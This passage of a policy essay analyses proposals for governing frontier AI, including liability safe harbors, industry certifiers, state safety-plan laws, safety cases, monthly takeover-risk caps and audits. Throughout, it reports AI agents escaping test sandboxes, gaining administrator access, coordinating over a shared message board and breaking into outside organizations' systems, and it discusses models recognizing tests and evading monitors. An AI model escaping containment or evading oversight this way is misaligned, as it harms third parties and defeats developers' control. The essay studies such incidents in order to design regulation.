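### One lab in Ball's scheme

The safe harbor gives developers a strong incentive to join only where they already face substantial liability. Suppose a lab called Alder sells a general-purpose model and expects to pay $40 million a year in lawsuits over what criminals do with it. If certification protected it from those lawsuits and cost $15 million a year, including the extra precautions, Alder would save $25 million a year by joining. If courts rarely made developers pay for misuse and Alder expected to lose only $5 million a year, it would do better to stay out.

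Alder chooses a certifier whose published standards require the company to watch for criminal requests and make its safeguards hard to bypass. The certifier audits Alder once a year, and Alder passes the first audit.

A gang then uses Alder's model to write convincing messages and steals $200 million from a bank's customers. The victims sue both the gang and Alder. If Alder has a certificate, it isn't liable unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Otherwise, it would have to defend its precautions in court. The victims can still pursue the gang, but they may never find it. Ball compares this protection to that of a phone company, which doesn't have to compensate people when someone else defrauds them by phone.

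The protection could have a limit. In one version Ball suggests, the full safe harbor would end at $500 million of property damage. If the gang had stolen $2 billion, a court might presume that Alder took reasonable care but let the victims prove otherwise, or Alder might have no protection.

At the next audit, the certifier finds that Alder has turned off misuse monitoring for its largest customer. It withdraws the certificate, and Alder is again exposed to ordinary lawsuits over misuse. Alder could also lose its protection through no fault of its own. If the certifier had ignored violations at another company, the government could cancel the certifier's license, and all of its clients would lose the safe harbor.

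The safe harbor covers misuse by others, so it would not have protected OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball thinks a developer should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and harms people. This is a sensible limit because a developer has far more control over its own experiments than over its customers.

The scheme's central exchange is still controversial. Amodei opposes such a shield, and Trump's adviser David Sacks objects to AI companies asking for exemptions from liability or antitrust law in return for making their products safe, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Ball would reply that a certified company has to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. Whether the exchange benefits the public depends on how much higher the certifiers set that standard.

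Ball has since proposed a version in which the companies write more of the rules. As SmarterX describes it, federal law would require each lab to publish a safety plan, and private auditors would check whether the lab followed its plan and how the lab governed recursive self-improvement. The government would license the auditors, much as it licenses accountants. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, wonders who would choose to audit AI labs when they could work at one.

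### How a certifier could compete by being lenient

Alder would get the same legal protection from any licensed certifier. If one certifier demands $15 million of precautions and another demands $5 million, Alder would save $10 million by choosing the second. It might also prefer whichever one finishes its audit soonest or asks the fewest questions. Ball hopes certifiers will compete by inventing cheaper ways to find real problems, but they could cut costs even further by missing those problems.

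Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust when many ratings turned out to be wrong. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. The SEC had officially recognized the main rating agencies, so a government license alone doesn't keep standards high.

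A certifier's strictness depends on whether it expects to lose its license for being lenient. Suppose leniency earns it an extra $20 million a year, and its license is worth $100 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a 20% chance each year of catching the certifier and revoking its license. Governments could strengthen the deterrent by requiring certifiers to deposit money that they forfeit along with the license. With a deposit of $100 million, the certifier would have $200 million to lose, and a 10% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it.

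Ball's group penalty is also meant to help. If a certifier loses its license, all its clients lose their safe harbor, so a careful lab has a reason to avoid a careless certifier. Thomas objects that the scheme also allows small certifiers for specialized uses of AI, whose few like-minded clients might put little pressure on one another. Thomas suggests a minimum number of clients for each certifier.

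The small number of frontier developers is a more basic problem. If 12 labs split evenly among three certifiers, each certifier would have four clients, and losing one would cost it about a quarter of its income. Officials would also hesitate to cancel a certifier's license if doing so exposed four major AI companies to lawsuits, including some that had followed every rule, so a certifier could reasonably guess that the government would give it another chance.

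### A single body for the industry

With a single body, companies can't shop for the most lenient certifier. Hassabis published his proposal on July 14, 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. At first, developers would choose whether to submit their frontier models, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

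The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would consult the labs on the first tests, but should eventually write its own and keep them private so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that most of the board should be independent of the industry, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

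The idea attracted unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC, which Kahn describes as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was more critical. He wanted a clear plan for making the system mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met its standards.

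The review before release would also come too late for accidents like the one in July. Hassabis would encourage frontier labs to maintain good cybersecurity and pay for safety research, but the only compulsory part he describes is the test before deployment.

Thomas had proposed a similar body in April, which every frontier company would have to join from the start. A new federal agency would approve the body's rules and could overrule its decisions. If a company released a model without completing the tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. Since every competitor would face the same rules, none would lose customers by following them. Thomas would turn the Frontier Model Forum into the new regulator. Most of the big labs already belong to this industry group, but it currently has no legal power over its members.

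FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. A consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Thomas replies that watching about a dozen AI labs is easier than watching more than 3,000 brokerages. That is true, but each lab would have much more influence over its regulator than a brokerage has over FINRA, because it would pay a larger share of the budget and be harder to expel.

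ProMarket published a proposal for a lighter version, voluntary AI ratings based on the system that American film studios created in the 1960s, when local rules about what theaters could show varied widely. The film ratings told parents what to expect without banning any film. An AI rating could likewise help a school or a bank choose a model. But film ratings work because people can read them before seeing the film. A rating on OpenAI's research model wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which never chose to use it.

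Sacks would accept some federal standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors had no ties to any AI company. He doubts that METR meets this condition and accused it of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). An industry-wide body would face similar suspicion if it borrowed many of its experts from the labs.

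### What the companies signed at the White House

On September 29, 2026, six technology executives and President Trump signed the short "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". News reports sometimes use only half of the title, so it can look like two agreements. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

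Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

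The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass very different audits.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't explain what it would do.

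The promises could still matter in court. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a state attorney general might sue a company that advertised outside audits it never had. In a negligence case, a victim could use the accord as evidence of the precautions a reasonable developer takes. Both possibilities depend on existing law, and a judge might decide that such general promises prove little.

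The wording also leaves room for disagreement. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the first commitment as covering models "during training and deployment". The July break-in happened during a test, after training and without any public release. The promise to prevent hacking was plainly a response to incidents like this, but a company could claim that the text allows it to leave its monitors off during tests. A regulator or a licensed certifier could settle such a dispute, but under the accord each company decides what its own promise means.

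### Companies judging their own risks

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, objects that self-regulation would let companies judge their own risks. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar argument in *Slippery slop*, citing Meta, which began to set up its own oversight around 2018. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that the company had been hiding evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. Khan wants the government to enforce existing law against AI companies now, and wants Congress to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision.

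The best reply is that any regulator, public or private, needs the companies' knowledge and can use it without letting them make the final decision. The companies can explain how their models work and pay for the computers that run the tests. Other people can decide what counts as safe. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work in this way:

- Only money from outside the AI industry pays for writing the safety standards.
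- Companies pay for shared testing tools, which all evaluators can use.
- Research institutions and nonprofits with a record of working in the public interest carry out the evaluations.

They would also have each company commit, for several years at a time, its funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't respond to a bad report by quietly withdrawing either. Thomas adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would at least make them argue for their rules in public.

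This reply is fairly convincing for a body with compulsory membership, an independent majority on its board and a government agency that can overrule it. It is weaker for Ball's certifiers, which are formally independent of the companies but need them as customers. It doesn't work for the White House accord, because a company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire another auditor the next year.

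## Mandatory safety plans and limits on risk

The White House accord includes no penalty for companies that break their promises. Laws on safety plans require developers to have a written plan that covers certain subjects, and they penalize developers who ignore their plans. Developers can still choose their own methods.

AI companies started writing safety plans before any law required them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, usually under a name like "safety framework". A good plan consists largely of if-then commitments, each pairing a measurable warning sign with a safeguard. For example, a company might commit that if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network on its own, nobody will run it, even internally, until the company can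 protect the model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. If the company can't, it has to stop work on the model until it can.

Karnofsky (2024) makes the main argument for leaving the methods to developers in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. Detailed rules written before then may be badly designed, but waiting for the research means tolerating a lot of risk. Karnofsky proposes that companies treat their safety plans like early versions of a software product, releasing them, finding problems and revising them repeatedly. The first versions will be vague and poorly justified, so critics should pay more attention to how often a company revises its plan and whether it resolves the open questions it lists.

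OpenAI's response to the July incident fits this argument. Within weeks, the company made monitoring compulsory during training and tests. A legislature would have needed much longer to write that rule, and probably wouldn't have thought of it in advance. But OpenAI could drop the rule next year. A law on safety plans could let a company adopt a new precaution just as quickly, then require the company to keep it or publish its reasons for dropping it.

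### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can show they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework.

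| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, with a threshold of 10^25 operations |
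| What they must write | A public safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and risk assessments for the state | A public safety framework and transparency reports | A framework for the AI Office (if they sign the Code) and records of their safety tests |
| Training and internal use | The framework covers internal use, but the report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access. | The scope includes models that a company develops in New York, as well as those it deploys there. | Developers must assess risks from development, but research before a model reaches the market is exempt. |
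| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay, for serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York has more room to adapt because a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office can also pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

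California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, since it earns that much about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework under SB 53.

The July incident exposes other gaps. OpenAI never offered its research model to outsiders, so California wouldn't have required a public report on it, although the company's framework and its risk assessments for the state should have covered internal use. OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in either. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to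 get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured no one, so the duty to report it would have depended on whether the agents' behavior counted as that kind of deception.

For a law meant to catch problems during development, which incidents companies must report matters more than how quickly. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much here, because OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day, well within New York's 72-hour limit. Reports on the warnings in May, June and early July would have been more useful, but those events were even less likely to meet the definition of a reportable incident.

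Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires yearly outside audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says companies will publish redacted summaries and give the state the full reports. The industry group TechNet objected that the law would make private auditors reach highly subjective conclusions. New York probably doesn't require audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) says legislators dropped them from the final version, and other accounts describe the Illinois requirement as the country's first. However, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law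 to apply.

The three states have about 20% of the US population but, by lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of its AI market. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the bill passed the state's House, it released a new governance framework designed to fit all three laws. So far, the state laws have given companies a common set of subjects to write about but have put little pressure on them to write demanding plans.

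### The EU's research exemption

The EU may soon have to decide how far its rules apply to research. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' escapes from tests, perhaps in December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. Reuters also reported the story. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since.

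Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. That requirement could weaken the companies' most obvious defense, which is that the act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

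This argument may work better for some models than for others. OpenAI's research model was purely internal, so the exemption seems to fit it well. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, which makes the exemption harder to claim, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only around 5% of the activity. In Anthropic's case, KultureGeek reports that a testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured the environment and gave Claude real internet access when it should have had only a simulation. Claude then got into three organizations' systems by fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Commission would have to decide whether Anthropic should have assessed the risk of a contractor's mistake.

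If the companies win, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments free of the EU's duties, as long as it used models it never intends to sell. If the Commission wins, a company that sells frontier models in Europe may have to assess the risks of its research as well as its products. The second outcome makes more sense as safety policy, because a sandbox escape does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale.

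### A safety case for each step

A law that only requires a plan doesn't limit risk, because a company could write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. One way to make the plan limit risk is to require a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable, before each major step, such as a training run, a dangerous experiment or the first internal use of a model. The company couldn't proceed without one. A regulator could review each case and refuse permission, or the company could approve its own cases and have outsiders check them.

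Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in safety cases for frontier AI:

- **Inability:** the model isn't capable of causing the harm.
- **Control:** the model may be capable of it, but monitoring and other safeguards would prevent it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

Suppose a company wants a new model to manage its training computers for two weeks. It might first argue that the model can't disable the activity logs, and show that the model still failed to do so after extra training on that task. If the model can disable them, the company needs a control argument, which claims that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model attempted sabotage. Engineers could plant 100 sabotage attempts and show that the company's monitors caught 99. Reviewers would ask whether a real attempt would look like the planted ones, and how much damage the missed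 attempt could have done. An alignment argument, which claims that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage, is the hardest to support because the model may recognize the tests.

As models improve, inability arguments stop working, and companies have to rely on the other two kinds. This had already happened to OpenAI by July. It was testing how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly argue that they were unable to, and its safety case would have depended on the sandbox. After the agents took over an internal service on July 4, a rule requiring a valid safety case at all times would have obliged OpenAI to make a new argument before it resumed testing.

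Such a rule would have worked in July because the evidence against the sandbox was plain. It would be harder to apply to a more capable model that showed no such warning signs. Westover's objection, that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, is strongest for a model like that. A strict regulator would then stop all work on such models, while a lenient one would accept weak arguments.

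### A cap on monthly risk

Lifland and colleagues accept that no argument will prove a powerful model safe, and propose a limit on how much risk a company may take. They consider this the ideal form of pacing, better than compute floors, if the government has time to prepare and can run it competently. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access at each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover during a set period, such as the next month. The company would have to keep a weighted average of these estimates below a legal maximum.

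Suppose three assessors estimate a company's risk for the next month at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.4%. With equal weights, the average is 1.2%, which would break a 1% limit. If the assessor with the highest estimate gets a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average falls to 0.96% and the company may proceed, although nothing about its work has changed. Lifland and colleagues would use the same weights for every company. That makes it harder to favor one company, but whoever chooses the assessors and weights would have great influence over the whole industry.

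An advantage of risk limits over simpler speed limits is that a company could reduce its estimated risk without slowing everything down. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, it could withdraw that model from internal use. It could also pay for more monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. Competitors would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower all of their risk estimates.

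Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting risk to roughly 1% a month, purely as an example. They assume that there are three frontier companies. They also suppose that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of takeover. They suppose that the limit could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

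They don't show how they got from these numbers to 1%, so the following calculation is a reconstruction. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk r, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^54. For a total risk of 40%, that chance has to be 60%:

(1 − r)^54 = 0.60, so r = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94%.

The same formula gives very different limits under other assumptions.

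| Companies | Months | Total risk | Monthly risk per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 75% (the full-speed estimate) | 2.5% |
| 3 | 18 | 40% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 30 | 40% | 0.57% |
| 6 | 18 | 40% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 18 | 10% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 0.019% |

The third row matters because the 18-month estimate assumes full-speed progress. If the cap slowed progress so that the dangerous period lasted 30 months, companies that each took a 0.94% risk every month would exceed a total of 40%. Six companies at that monthly level would create a total risk of 64% over 18 months, even if they all obeyed the law. To limit the total, a government would have to lower each company's share whenever a new competitor reached the frontier. Lifland and colleagues also expect the risk to be lower early in the period, so they would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

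They admit that even 1% is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a chance of at most 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour that an aircraft has a catastrophic failure of a given kind. Over a month of continuous flight, that adds up to less than 1 in 1 million. Spread evenly over the roughly 730 hours in a month, 0.94% is about 1 in 77,000 per hour, some 13,000 times the aviation limit. The harm would also be far worse than a plane crash, since humanity could permanently lose control of its future. The comparison makes aviation look slightly safer than it is, because thousands of aircraft fly at once and only a few companies train frontier models, but that doesn't come close to explaining the difference.

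A limit of 1% is therefore hard to defend as a safe level. Lifland and colleagues chose the figure because they think the alternative is worse, and they would lower it if China regulated its companies similarly. People who reject their estimate of 75%, or who think a US slowdown needn't depend on China, have little reason to accept 1%.

The estimates are the other weak point. AI risk assessors have no takeovers to study, whereas aviation engineers can test parts until they fail and study decades of flights. METR's published report on risks at several frontier companies gives no probabilities. The event assessors would have to predict is also hard to define. Lifland and colleagues consider dating a takeover from when a chief executive can no longer shut down the company's own data center, or from a much later point such as a billion deaths. The later events are easier to agree on, but by then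 it may be too late for a government to act. Assessors could also forecast smaller events, such as sandbox escapes, which happen often enough to show whose estimates deserve trust.

The cap would still make companies explain how they plan to handle surprises. An assessor would want to know what happens if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and who has the authority to shut it down. Companies should answer such questions anyway, and the answers would be useful even if the estimated risk percentages were inaccurate.

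### Amodei's risk assessments and safety thresholds

Two of Amodei's five principles fall between requiring a plan and capping risk. The first would require a risk assessment when training or internal use begins. This would close the gap in California's reporting rules, because OpenAI would have had to assess its research model before anyone knew whether it would become a product. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that Anthropic has begun to assess its own models at these stages.

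The other principle, pacing the frontier, adds a stronger penalty. Mynavi News explains that the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. A company that could ignore a $1 million fine would take this seriously, because stopping a large training run would idle some of the most expensive computers in the world. Officials would still need judgment to decide whether a model had reached a particular capability level and whether the required safeguards worked, but they would not have to estimate total risk.

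Amodei now wants more than the existing laws require. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois bills, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he argued transparency was no longer enough, partly because the company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity. However, the framework Anthropic published that month asked for risk reports only every six months and incident reports within 15 days. Companies can train and use several models in six months, so Amodei's current proposal to link assessments to each new model is a clear improvement.

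### What companies have committed to

The existing safety plans are a poor basis for a legal limit. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%.

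| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These scores cover companies' written commitments rather than their practices, so they don't measure how safe the companies are. They also reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The scoring involves judgment and holds a very young field to the standards of much older ones. The assessment dates from 2025, before OpenAI released its new framework.

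Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen risks. They planned for known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but few had a process for noticing new ones. In July, while testing for hacking ability, OpenAI ran into a danger it had not planned for, which was agents using a shared service to work together. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

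Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A law that fines companies for breaking their own plans could make such wording more common. A company can violate a plan that says "we will stop training if a model escapes its sandbox" but not one that says "we may consider stopping", so lawyers will prefer the second version unless the law also says what a plan must commit the company to.

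Karnofsky argued that critics should judge early plans by how they improve, but the companies don't do especially well by that measure either. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a commitment because it had learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient.

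The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection, that a company can file one document to satisfy the law and follow another. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 but kept its existing safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, which often reveal things that embarrass the companies. But he doesn't see how to write a reporting rule that a determined company couldn't game.

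A company that files one safety policy and follows another isn't necessarily dishonest. If the policy it follows is stricter, the public gets more safety than the law can enforce, but the company can drop the extra commitments without a fine and will be most tempted to when they become expensive. If the policy it follows is weaker, the company is breaking the law, but the state needs a way to find out. An employee may be the first to notice. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, but MultiState reports that New York's final law does not. The public can't easily compare the two policies, because California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

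### Regulating the company as a whole

One reply to Mowshowitz is to regulate the company's whole operation and treat its documents as evidence of how the company works. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. Their rules would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI, and would cover its security, staff, internal decisions and research as well as its models. Banks already work under similar rules, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

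Part of their case is that models are hard to define in law. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and math because the company had trained it to reason before answering. It almost certainly used less computing power than the thresholds legislators were then discussing. Computing power is also hard to count, because a law would have to say whether to include training runs that failed and had to restart, or the work of producing artificial training data. A threshold based on dangerous behavior would be worse, since it would give companies a reason not to look for that behavior. A company's spending is much easier to check and changes more slowly.

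Some dangers also come from several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Either might be safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. They also warn that many small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one. The July incident, in which roughly 1,200 agents used the same message board, makes that warning look reasonable.

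Under their approach, a company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model. The law could go further and require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that governance would be a good place to start, since it had the largest gap between the typical company and the best existing practice, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

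This approach would make it harder for a company to give the state one policy and follow another internally. If the law covers how a company makes decisions, the regulator's review includes the policy managers actually use, so a separate document for the state offers less protection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this problem directly, and they deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. SB 53 already takes this approach in part. It combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold and covers internal governance, but most of its duties still concern particular frontier models.

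Companies might try to avoid the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that a rule for companies that spend over $1 billion would miss many of the developers that matter if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They still think the largest companies would need special rules, but admit they have no good answer for the rest.

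Regulating the whole company also requires knowing more than what is in its safety plan. To check whether managers follow the plan they filed, someone has to see the decisions they make and the experiments they run.

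## What independent auditors can find out

Compute floors, approvals and safety plans all require someone outside the company to find out what happens inside it. How much an outsider can learn depends partly on what the company lets them see, but better access won't help them answer a question that nobody knows how to answer.

### From public documents to checks on the chips

An outsider with no special access can read what a company publishes and test the products it sells. This can reveal a dangerous ability in a public model, but it reveals nothing about a model the company never releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four higher levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

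| Assurance | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks or a few months of test runs, with some safeguards off, plus interviews and written answers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company hides, and differences between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months with samples of training logs, compute records, decision records and past incidents | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
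| High | Years of continuous access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or tampering in the chip supply chain |
| Very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

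Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that limited assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000 per audit and moderate assurance $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily afford any of these. The harder problem is that some of the methods don't exist yet. In January 2026, when auditors could provide only limited assurance, Brundage and colleagues expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought the higher levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

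Employee-like access doesn't fit in one row. An embedded evaluator can read internal messages and ask engineers what happened, which is close to high assurance. But a small team can look at only part of the company's work, and it relies mostly on logs the company keeps. The team should be good at noticing when staff ignore a rule, but much worse at ruling out a secret project.

Audit results also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor who had approved OpenAI's sandbox in early June would have had to withdraw that approval by early July, when OpenAI investigated an outage and found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service.

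### The share of compute that served customers

An auditor could enforce the proposed 70% minimum for outside customers by picking chip-hours at random from a company's log and checking what the chips were used for. If the company had mislabeled 5% of its chip-hours, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. That isn't much work, but the auditor would need to see enough of each job to tell what it was for.

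This check can't find chips that the company left out of the log. To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with something harder to falsify, such as purchase records, a site's electricity use or measurements from the chips. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking compute well is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

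The precision an auditor needs depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen hope to limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could tell a company that uses 50% of its compute to serve customers from one that uses 70%, but couldn't tell 66% from 70%. Still, the share has a definite value, and engineers know roughly what they would have to build to measure it.

### Whether an experiment followed its plan

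Auditors have a harder time checking whether a particular experiment went as planned, because AI agents produce far more records than people can read. The best evidence on this comes from METR's inquiry into the July incident.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, it provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which were in the first set. To estimate what was still missing, METR chose 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent action that had produced each one. It concluded it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board records, so this check wouldn't have detected a determined cover-up, but it is a good way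 to detect an incomplete search.

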